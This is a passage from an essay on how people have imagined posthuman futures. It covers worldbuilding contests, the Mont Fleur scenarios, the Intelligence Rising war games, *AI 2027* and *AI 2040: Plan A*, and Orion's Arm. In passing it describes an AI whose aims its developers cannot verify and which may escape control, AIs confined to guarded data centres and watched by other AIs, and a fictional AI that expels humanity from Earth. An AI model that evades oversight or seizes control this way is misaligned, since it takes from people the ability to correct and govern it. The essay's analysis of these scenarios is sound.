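The contest may have had more effect on the people who entered. Mani says it was one of the first times that some of her colleagues, who study disasters, had tried to imagine things going well. They found it hard and held back for much of the process, but it gave them ideas for new messages. In experiments by Fernando and colleagues, people who described their own utopia became more willing to act, which also suggests that writing a world can matter even if few people read it. But the contest had only 352 participants, so it can't have affected many people this way.

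The organisers had called the contest a first step and planned to try more radical ground rules later. The Future of Life Institute's next big creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), went in nearly the opposite direction, with entrants making educational material about the risks of superintelligence. It drew more than 180 submissions, and the top prize was again $20,000.

### Two contests in 2026

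Two newer contests are about futures much closer to the present. The $5,000 Protopian Prize is for stories about people who gradually make the world better, without a revolution or a perfect society at the end. Its two categories for 2026 are public AI and democratic futures. In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, Schroeder says he and the other judges want futures that improve somewhat through actions we already know we can take. The contest's website listed no winners as of late September 2026. A story about posthumans could probably qualify, but little in the brief encourages one.

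GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?* offers $100,000 in prizes, including $40,000 for first place. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI systems.) Entrants must imagine that the best AI stops getting more capable on 1 September 2026 but keeps getting faster and cheaper. By 2040 the world has the equivalent of one powerful chip for each of eight billion people, so everyone can use a system as good as the best of 2026 at any time. Entries can be stories or essays of 1,000 to 5,000 words and are due by 31 October. After a first screening, the three judges, who include the novelist Neal Stephenson, will read only the ten best entries. The organisers plan to announce the winners in December.

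GPU World's premise rules out superintelligence, and its organisers call the result a "mundane" future. The contest will therefore add little to the stock of posthuman scenarios, apart from any entries in which cheap AI doctors extend healthy life far beyond its present limits. But its rules avoid the problem Kokotajlo identified. They specify what the technology can do and let entrants decide whether the result is good. The organisers suggest both endlessly patient tutors and endless surveillance as possibilities. The Future of Life Institute required a good result and left much of the technology to the entrants, who could choose whatever made that result easier to reach.

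A future contest about posthumans could combine the two approaches. Organisers could assign each team a difficult assumption by lot, such as that alignment is hard or that superintelligence arrives within a year of AGI, and ask for the best future the team can reach from there. Some teams might not find a good one, which would also be useful to know.

The organisers could also learn from GPU World, which allows entrants to use language models but discourages it because the results tend to be less original and their flaws become especially obvious when judges read many of them together. This matters for any contest meant to widen the range of imagined futures, because a thousand entries drafted with the same few models might contain fewer different worlds than the institute's 144.

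## Scenario workshops and role-play: Mont Fleur and Intelligence Rising

The 2022 contestants wrote their worlds without the governments they hoped to influence. In a scenario workshop, decision-makers, or people playing them, help develop the scenarios. The most famous workshop, Mont Fleur, took place in South Africa at the end of apartheid. More recently, researchers have used a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising to explore a race to build advanced AI. Both exercises stop before the posthuman stage, but participants in a 2025 workshop discussed what should happen after AGI.

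### Thirty stories become four

In mid-1991, Nelson Mandela had been out of prison for over a year and talks on ending white rule in South Africa were under way. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise another big conference on the country's economic future. He instead put together a team of 22 politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) describes the project as the work of a left-of-centre group, though its members disagreed about a great deal. Adam Kahane of the oil company Shell facilitated the exercise. He recalls on the Reos Partners website that his department at Shell looked for signs of change around the world and turned them into stories that executives used to test their strategies.

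The team met three times between September 1991 and March 1992, for three days each time, at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town. Members spoke for themselves, not their organisations. They first agreed on what was wrong with the country, then came up with 30 stories about the next ten years. Members didn't have to like a story, but it had to be plausible and consistent, which ruled out one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa. A member of Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), proposed "Growth through Repression", a play on the ANC's slogan "Growth through Redistribution". This started a discussion that would have been out of place at a party meeting.

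Nine stories survived, and by the end of the second workshop the team had cut them to four. They fit together as answers to three questions, asked in order:

| Question | Scenario if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the parties negotiate a settlement? | *Ostrich*: the government still doesn't represent most of the country |
| Is the transition quick and decisive? | *Lame Duck*: a weak coalition can't get much done |
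| Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? | *Icarus*: the government pursues popular policies that it can't afford for long |

If all three answers are yes, the country gets *Flight of the Flamingos*, with democracy and growth that benefits everyone. Each question matters only if the previous answer was yes, so the three yes-or-no questions produce four futures rather than eight. This makes the set much easier to remember than the ten worlds of the thousand-year study.

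It also makes the set rather one-sided. The team said it wanted to stimulate debate, but three of its stories are warnings and the fourth shows the reward for heeding them. A satirist at the time compared South Africa's scenarios to a medieval morality play, with the ostrich in hell and the flamingos in heaven.

### Sermons, phone-ins and economic policy

The scenarios were launched to the press at Johannesburg's airport on 27 August 1992, according to the University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992). A national newspaper carried the 14-page report as an insert, and the team made a 30-minute video with cartoons. Team members spoke to more than 50 groups, including the leadership of the ANC and of the governing National Party. Soon a preacher recommended the flamingo scenario in a Sunday sermon, and people discussed the lame duck scenario on a rural radio phone-in.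 F. W. de Klerk, the National Party's leader, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich."

So for a while, South Africa had a small canon of scenarios. It helped that people there were already used to debating the country's future through scenarios. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes how Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, had caused a sensation in 1986 with his "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios.

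The claim that Mont Fleur changed economic policy rests mainly on the *Icarus* scenario. Many on the left assumed that a new government could quickly spend its way out of poverty, but the scenario team, which included some of the left's most influential economists, warned against trying. The government elected in 1994 then surprised people with its fiscal caution. Daily Maverick lists Trevor Manuel, who later became finance minister, and Tito Mboweni, who later ran the central bank, among the participants. Thought Leader, a South African blog site, repeats remarks that Kahane collected from both men. Mboweni gave the assurance that "we are not Icarus", and Manuel described an indirect path from Mont Fleur to GEAR, the government's cautious economic programme of 1996.

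This is better evidence of use than we have for any of the posthuman scenarios so far, because two people who made the policy connected it with the workshops. But our source for both remarks is the man who ran the workshops. The ANC also had other reasons to change course. Mandela met regularly with the country's leading businessmen, large companies sponsored scenarios of their own, and investors could take their money elsewhere. Many commentators credit or blame a 1993 loan from the International Monetary Fund. Padayachee and Fine, in *The role and influence of the IMF on economic policy*, object that nobody has produced hard evidence for this. The same objection applies to Mont Fleur. The workshops probably gave politicians who were already changing their minds a convenient way to explain why, which is a real effect but smaller than admirers claim.

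The workshops also produced personal ties across the political divide while the participants' organisations were negotiating the country's future. The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the ANC, had nobody on the team, so these ties didn't extend to it. Global Business Network admits that the party's absence weakened the project.

### Playing the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a role-play in which participants act for governments, companies or other parties as a scenario unfolds. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out the first version in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports that they had run more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 players.

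Early games had few rules. Each lasted four to eight turns, and a turn covered one or two years. The players negotiated and chose their actions, some of them secret, and the facilitator decided what happened and described the new state of the world. Players were supposed to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions could be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

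In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because they received a basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Newspapers had confirmed that somebody had developed AGI, and their sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. The game ended where a posthuman scenario would begin.

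Such games were hard to compare, so the designers added a structure. In the later version, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn works as follows:

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as a new law, a treaty or a cyberattack.
3. It also divides its AI research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which inventions depend on which others.
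4. All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out the results together.

The tree has two branches, one for AI that models language and the world, and another for AI that learns by acting in more and more complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be a single AGI with goals of its own or a wide range of AI services. Each team has scores for its budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed. When a team deploys its most advanced system, a roll of the dice usually determines whether the system is safe.

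### What 43 games suggest

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. The companies usually raced each other. They lectured governments about safety but cut corners on it themselves. Teams stole one another's research in nearly every game. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing side often attacked to stop the other from deploying its AI. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to get its chip factories.

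Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about AI risk. Games went better when the teams cooperated early or paused before the highest level. The researchers came to think that rival governments need to agree well in advance that whoever wins will leave the others their independence. The researchers all live in Western countries, and they say they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms.

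Several teams often finish their most advanced systems on the last turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each of *k* systems has a probability *s* of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is *sᵏ*. With three systems and a probability of 80 per cent each (an invented figure), that chance is 51 per cent. Separate rolls probably overstate the danger from having several developers, because real companies may copy each other's safety methods, which would tend to work or fail together. If they always worked or failed together, the chance that all three systems are safe would stay at 80 per cent.

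Some of the conclusions were built into the rules, so we can't treat the games as 43 experiments. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and they let companies outrun governments that didn't act early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they based the paper on their own recollections, which a fourth colleague helped them sort into themes. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games.

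The players were a narrow group too, mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America. They tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, which may reflect the players more than China. A player also faces no real consequences from deployment, so someone who wants to see how the story ends may take a risk that a real executive wouldn't, although a real executive would also stand to make a fortune by taking it.

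Some evidence supports role-play as a way to forecast. Avin and colleagues cite research in which groups who acted out real conflicts predicted the parties' decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine the other side's position. But those parties were human. A player can make a reasonable attempt at being a Chinese defence minister, but can't become any cleverer to play a superintelligence.

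The games have also left no scenarios that people can refer to by name. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns of play, such as "cooperation is hard", but a reader can't follow any one game from beginning to end. The team at Mont Fleur threw away 26 of its 30 stories and made sure people would remember the rest. The designers of Intelligence Rising could do something similar by choosing four contrasting games, naming them and publishing what happened on each turn. (The forecasters behind *AI 2027* used tabletop exercises in preparing a written scenario.)

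For now, the players benefit most. According to Sarma and colleagues, decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. In a game, players see the effects of their decisions within minutes, for example when a treaty collapses because somebody forgot to protect a laboratory from hackers. The facilitators' impression, from conversations during and just after the games, is that many players leave with a stronger sense that AI could change the world dramatically. The team left a more rigorous evaluation to a separate study.

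### Trials with working experts

Researchers have tested ordinary scenario planning more carefully. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues studied real workshops at three American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners.

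The participants judged a list of possible investments a few days before the workshop. Each then read one scenario and spent the morning discussing it in a group. Each group member had 100 points to divide among the investments and could veto up to three as wasteful in that scenario. They then judged the investments again. In the afternoon, they heard about all the scenarios and gave their final judgements.

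People who worked through a single scenario tended to shift their judgements of investments to match it. At the second agency, a port, participants changed 71 per cent of their judgements after the morning session. Across all investments, 47 per cent of these changes were favourable and 53 per cent unfavourable. The favourable share was 63 per cent for investments that the participants' group had found useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share was 69 per cent for those it had found wasteful. People who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements. This fits the laboratory evidence that a future seems more likely once we have imagined it, and suggests that the effect occurs in professionals too.

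Average confidence at the port stayed at 81 per cent, even though participants had changed most of their judgements by the end of the day.

At the third agency, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
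| The second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside funds for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The remaining choices were for a fourth strategy, the second least flexible. The shift resembles the move from plan A to plan B in the earlier example of a world assembly. It is the best evidence we have that considering several futures leads experts to keep more options open, although they still chose the least flexible strategy half the time.

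There was no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some people would have changed their answers simply because they answered the same questions twice, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have made them equally flexible. No one could check whether the final advice was better, because the investments have to last for decades.

An earlier experiment by Meissner and Wulf in 2013 did look at the quality of decisions. Scenario planning made participants less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may accept a plan that saves 90 jobs out of 100 but reject one that loses ten. Participants also rated their decisions as better, but they were students, and people who have just worked hard on a decision may well think more highly of it. A 2001 study found that companies that use scenarios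 tend to grow faster and earn more, though perhaps successful companies have more time for scenarios.

### A workshop on what comes after AGI

The 2025 workshop on post-AGI outcomes came much closer to discussing posthuman futures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition with "locusts", beings that use every resource to make more of themselves. Suppose the locusts and a gentler civilisation start out equal in size, but the locusts grow by 10 per cent a year while the gentler civilisation spends a little on art and friendship and grows by 9 per cent (the figures are invented). After 500 years, the gentler civilisation will be about a hundredth the size of the other. This is a harsher version of the competition in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. The gentler civilisation needs some way to limit the locusts' growth or to defend what it has.

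Richard Ngo, a writer and researcher on AI, assumed that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence. He therefore looked for good relationships between unequals, such as those between parents and children. The comparison is limited because children usually become their parents' equals, while unaltered humans might never catch up with a superintelligence.

Other speakers stayed closer to the present. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two states can compete and still look after their people. Two speakers talked about scenarios themselves. Anna Yelizarova, who had helped run the 2022 worldbuilding contest, discussed how to plan for AI's effects on the economy. Beatrice Erkers presented one future in which countries agree to limit AI that acts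 on its own, and another in which many separate groups develop technology without central control.

After the event, one of the organisers still thought nobody had described a particularly plausible path on which the world continues to respect human interests after AGI. He thought the best available plan was still to ask an AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He found that comparisons with history helped people think concretely about the future, but wished he had pressed the speakers for precise predictions, even implausible ones. He also worried that the event would give the impression that calm experts had everything under control.

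His wish for more precision suggests that the workshop lacked a set of worked-out worlds to compare. The talks offered arguments about what might make a posthuman future good or bad. "Locusts" could still become as handy a name as "Ostrich", but so far it describes a danger without a story about how we get there.

A Mont Fleur for posthuman futures would face a further difficulty, because nobody at a workshop today can speak for minds that don't exist yet. Their absence is a bigger gap than Inkatha's. The South African team was planning for the next ten years, and several of its members could expect to help govern the country for much of that time. Organisers could still invite people who will make some of the early decisions, such as legislators working on the rights of digital minds, and give them four named futures to test a draft law against. As at the transport agencies, participants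 should judge the draft before they read any of the stories. A second group should spend the same day discussing the draft without the stories.

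## Forecasters' scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Few politicians could name a posthuman future, but some have read *AI 2027*, a forecast of how the race towards one might end. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the group thinks the United States should do instead of racing. Both scenarios reach superintelligence, but in *Plan A* the group put most of its ideas about what comes afterwards in an epilogue and a supplement.

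### Writing a forecast as a story

Kokotajlo had practised writing scenarios before *AI 2027*. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, he recalls a workshop on writing short ones at AI Impacts, a small think tank where he once worked. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, also titled *AI 2027*, calls his predictions for 2026 "shockingly accurate".

BMann Consulting's *Article* reproduces the team's account of how it wrote *AI 2027*. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until it reached an ending. It then scrapped everything and did it again. The team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. The first ending was bleak, so it wrote another branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people informed the story.

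The story also relies on extending trends. The research group METR has found that the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially for years. *AI 2027* makes the controversial prediction that each doubling will take less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Any number of doublings would then fit within 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so task length would grow without limit within five years, whereas steady six-month doublings would make the tasks about 1,000 times longer. A small disagreement about the shape of the curve can therefore shift the predicted arrival of superintelligence by many years.

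AI 2027 describes an American company, OpenBrain, that by 2027 is using a system named Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster. The company can't tell whether Agent-4 shares its aims, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the system if it carries on, but stopping would mean giving up its lead. One branch of the story ends in human extinction and the other with a few people holding power permanently. Inference Magazine's reviewer recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

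### Who read it, and how it has held up

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Kokotajlo says in Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* that it went "mega viral". One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed him without it. The scenario reached far more people than any world from the 2022 contest. This is weaker evidence that people have used it, because a vice president can read a scenario without changing what he does.

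Admirers of *AI 2027* think the forecast has done well so far. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), credits it with predicting how quickly AI coding agents would take over in early 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it "so far remarkably accurate". Neither is a neutral judge, since Alexander co-wrote the forecast and Mowshowitz shares the main worry behind it.

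Kokotajlo is more guarded about the accelerating trend. He thinks it is coming true, but it's hard to tell because METR's tests have become too easy for the best systems. His median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, and *Plan A* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody intervenes. He and his colleagues now expect the decisive steps somewhat later than in *AI 2027*.

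The successful predictions so far also come from the early chapters, which depend mostly on how fast AI improves. The endings depend on what a superintelligence with the wrong aims would do, and we can't infer much about that from coding agents arriving on schedule.

### Testing a policy by telling its story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published between the two scenarios, explains why the group writes policy as fiction. It proposes that anyone who recommends a policy for advanced AI should be able to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious chance to get ahead.

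The best example comes from the group's work on *Plan A*. The writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they reached that point in the story, they realised a robust agreement would need ways for each side to check what the other was doing, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it. This also changed what they recommend governments do now.

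The group applies the same test to other people's proposals:

- *Retraining workers.* This has helped after earlier waves of automation, but an AI that can do all office work may soon do the jobs people retrain for.
- *Beating China to AGI.* Suppose America wins by a year. Supporters have to explain what it does with that year, and whether it sabotages the Chinese projects, sells them its technology or just enjoys the growth.
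- *Making companies pay for harm.* In the world of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is afraid of losing both the race and control of its AI. A threat of lawsuits has little force if the worst outcome would leave nobody to sue.

A policy that passes the test isn't necessarily good. The group compares the test to asking builders for a blueprint and a budget before awarding a contract, which rules out some bad bids without settling which one to accept. For a small policy, it suggests asking how much you had to change the expected future before the policy made any difference.

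The permanent law on digital minds from the earlier example would pass scenario scrutiny, because it works very well in one future. This method can find flaws in a plan, but only in the futures somebody thinks to test. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this. It says that anchoring too much on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and that policies should also work in other plausible worlds.

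The test also depends on who decides what is plausible. One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everybody follows their interests may itself be unrealistic. The group allows such behaviour but wants the writer to give reasons for it. Having an opponent write the story would probably be a harder test, because people are good at imagining how their own plans succeed.

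### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum announcing *Plan A*, stresses that *Plan A* is a recommendation, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. The discussion lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They assume that America makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests. This is close to the rule Kokotajlo wanted for the 2022 worldbuilding contest.

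| Date | What happens in *Plan A* |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to slow down |
| Early 2030s | Both raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate |
| 2033 | A "citizen's dividend" begins, at $25,000 per person a year |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AIs as capable as top human experts |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
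| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows |

China agrees to the deal because it shares America's fears and is behind, so a tie would suit it. Because neither side trusts the other, inspectors from both countries watch the factories that make AI chips and the data centres that use them, and companies have to publish their research methods. Each country also builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side destroys its own exposed computers to keep them from the other, so neither can use the computers built during the deal to race ahead.

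The group considered a complete halt but expects it would not last, because treaties rarely do. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. He also reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest might need more than a decade to produce a dangerous AI, so the world has to finish its safety research before then.

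To the public, change still feels fast during the slowdown. According to a footnote that one reader quotes under the announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year. People live in new robot-built apartments, and goods are extremely cheap. Kokotajlo expects new ideologies, some of them invented by AIs, to replace today's political factions. He thinks society will change more slowly than the economy because humans will still think at their usual speed, even with much faster assistants advising them.

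The dividend needs more explanation than the rest. It grows 64-fold in two years, to $1.6 million per person, while the participating nations limit their economies to one doubling a year, which would allow a fourfold rise. The gap may arise because the dividend depends on the supply of computing power and the figures are adjusted for rapidly falling prices.

In *Plan A*, billions of expert AIs are working on alignment by the mid-2030s, perhaps at 100 times human speed. Like Hanson's ems, they are posthuman in speed, even if a brilliant person could follow each of their thoughts. The scenario's posthuman stage therefore begins before the epilogue, although hardly anybody in the debate describes it that way. In his summary, Alexander describes the AIs mainly as a workforce and a security risk, locked in guarded data centres while other AIs watch them.

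Around 2040, if researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers. The American president still makes everyday decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them for a coup. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives something like *Plan A* a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe is therefore about 4 to 17 per cent.

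### Galaxies in the epilogue

The superintelligences of 2040 solve the philosophical problems that can be solved and help human governments plan a future in space. Alexander says the group left this part out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would be "weirded out" by descriptions of the auction that allocates galaxies.

Everyone gets a claim to part of the reachable universe and may sell it. Universal rights include bans on slavery and torture. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes further ideas from the epilogue and its supplement on space governance. People who behaved altruistically might receive a tenth of all resources. The world could also distribute resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, another 10 per cent in a century and another in a millennium.

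The supplement also deals with enforcement. If settlers conquer a neighbouring galaxy, the news could take millions of years to reach anyone who might object. The supplement suggests that every probe leaving for another star should carry a "nightwatchman ASI", a superintelligence that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this one-sentence suggestion into a proposal. The nightwatchman would be stronger than anyone in its colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It would prevent theft, enormous suffering and any experiment that could destroy the universe, and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves.

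Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules could last for ever, and that a bug in identical nightwatchmen could affect every colony at once. Varied designs would avoid a shared bug but make it more likely that at least one has a flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless somebody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow rules. The Culture's Minds also hold overwhelming power, but Banks could decide that they were benevolent because he was writing fiction.

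The LessWrong critic objects to the sale of galaxies because people who were rich when AGI arrived could buy other people's claims and stay richer forever. Minds need usable energy to run, so somebody with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as somebody with one. After the Soviet Union ended, Russians received tradable shares in state companies, and within a decade a few people had gained control. The critic would either ban the sale of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs, or allocate only the space within 1,000 light years at first and leave each further shell for later generations. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell would contain seven times as many as the first 1,000 light years, so most of the wealth would remain unallocated.

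One reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds. The critic proposes counting all copies of a person as one claimant, but a copy that has lived separately for 1,000 years might strongly object to being counted with the others.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter makes a contrary prediction about the sales. If everybody holds roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The same commenter worries about religious fundamentalists running large parts of the universe. Another replies that live-and-let-live has worked better than most alternatives and that a dogma is unlikely to stay the same for more than a few thousand years. A third asks what would stop believers from telling an AI to keep them faithful permanently. A member of the scenario's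 team says that people should mostly leave such questions to wiser AIs at that point, but that the team wanted to sketch some concrete answers anyway.

The epilogue adds depth on property and law, which *Deep Utopia* barely covers. People debating the epilogue have written much less about what owners would do with a galaxy. A LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, calls the scenario halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty, and says it probably makes the future seem more relatable than it will be.

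There are good reasons to keep this material separate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asks who such scenarios are for, since politicians neither know nor care about acausal trade (roughly, cooperation between parties who can't communicate). Others reply that politicians' staff may read them, and that a scenario can lead politicians to ask its authors for advice. Even a sympathetic summary by the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, skips the epilogue because it is "far too early" to predict such things.

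But the separation also hides a connection between the two parts. According to the LessWrong critic, the supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share of the universe will spend the dangerous years fighting for position when they should be cooperating on safety. If that is right, the rules for dividing galaxies affect behaviour in the 2030s, when the deal most needs to hold. A paragraph in the main text could make this point to legislators without discussing auctions. It could explain that some decisions made before 2040 will be hard to reverse afterwards, and name them.

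### Objections to the main text

Many critics think the politics are naive. One doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, where the United States could easily strike them. Others think China would accept equality with America but never a deal that preserves an American lead. Mowshowitz replies that if they are right there may be no deal to make, though many agreements looked impossible until they were signed. He cites COVID, when governments locked people down for months and handed out trillions in cash, but that example shows only that radical policies can become possible in a crisis, not that they will work.

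Alexander responds that political change comes in crises and that whoever has a plan ready has the advantage. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. In these replies, neither explains how a real president would come to behave like the one in the story. Another reader noticed that the group hasn't written a scenario in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies, though it could. Voters dislike those companies, and a candidate with such a simple answer might well beat one who promised a complicated treaty.

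Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts, complains that the "selective optimism" of *Plan A* makes it hard for readers to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. The winning worlds of the 2022 contest have the same problem. Larsen answers with a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Ngo would also remove the dates so that readers don't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz thinks, probably rightly, that critics would then complain about the missing dates.

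One detailed scenario can also draw attention away from others, so *Plan A* briefly describes four alternatives. In Plan B, America sabotages its rivals to gain time. In Plan C, the leading project uses its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D, everyone races. Plan S shuts down frontier development. These labels are as short as those of the climate pathways, and people have begun to use them in arguments. Nate Soares, for instance, who campaigns for a halt, doubts that Plan A would work but hopes that attempting it would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. A small shared set of scenarios may therefore be forming among specialists, though they differ in how the world reaches superintelligence and hardly at all in what happens afterward.

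The deepest disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming. If it isn't, *Plan A* would restrict research and computing needlessly, and the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks its controls would be authoritarian either way. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right. He suggests agreeing now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make everybody more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already crossed earlier red lines.

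### Have others written rivals?

The AI Futures Project planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo told Sun that he hoped many other people would write scenarios. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* reports that *Plan A*, in its postscript, asks critics to compare it with real alternatives rather than with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

Most of the responses are commentary. Mowshowitz's long collection contains endorsements, objections and a link to an unofficial visual novel of the story. It also mentions one critic, Bleys Goodson, who is looking for a less authoritarian route but doesn't have a plan yet. Forethought's essay is useful worldbuilding, but it develops one institution from the scenario rather than proposing a different future.

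The nearest thing to a rival to *AI 2027* is the set of scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank, built from yes-or-no questions. The team finished in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, so the set wasn't a response to it. The AI Futures Project followed the path it found most likely and then added a branch, while the Brussels team set out to describe several different futures. Readers who see several futures side by side are less likely to take any of them for the forecast, but a single story with villains and a deadline is easier to remember.

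The two projects weren't fully independent, because the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Scenarios from people who reject the AI Futures Project's premises would add more range, but those people have the least reason to write them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for example, found *Plan A* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start.

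## Curated collections: Orion's Arm, Tegmark's twelve futures and later maps

The AI Futures Project asked its critics for rival scenarios but received mostly comments. Readers who want to compare many posthuman futures need someone to collect them, and any collector has to leave some out. The largest collection is Orion's Arm, a fictional universe that volunteers have been building online since 2000. Others fit on a page, including the twelve futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) and two maps of possible futures that appeared online in 2026.

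### A future history by hundreds of people

Orion's Arm covers the next ten thousand years and has had hundreds of contributors. Most of their work is in the Encyclopaedia Galactica, an online encyclopaedia whose "present day" is around the year 12,000. The blogger Fernando Borretti, in *The Best of Orion's Arm*, calls the project "a wiki without a franchise". The documentation is the main work and there are few stories, whereas Star Wars fans document films that already exist. One of the four founders, Anders Sandberg, later studied brain emulation with Bostrom at Oxford.

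In the official history of Orion's Arm, machines take over gradually. AIs that side with humans struggle against AIs that don't, and the latter leave for other stars. About five centuries into the space age, nanotechnology gets out of control and civilisation collapses, leaving only pockets of survivors. An AI called GAIA expels nearly everyone from Earth. Roughly a thousand years after civilisation recovers, godlike minds called archailects divide known space among themselves, and most of their empires stay fairly stable for 6,000 years.

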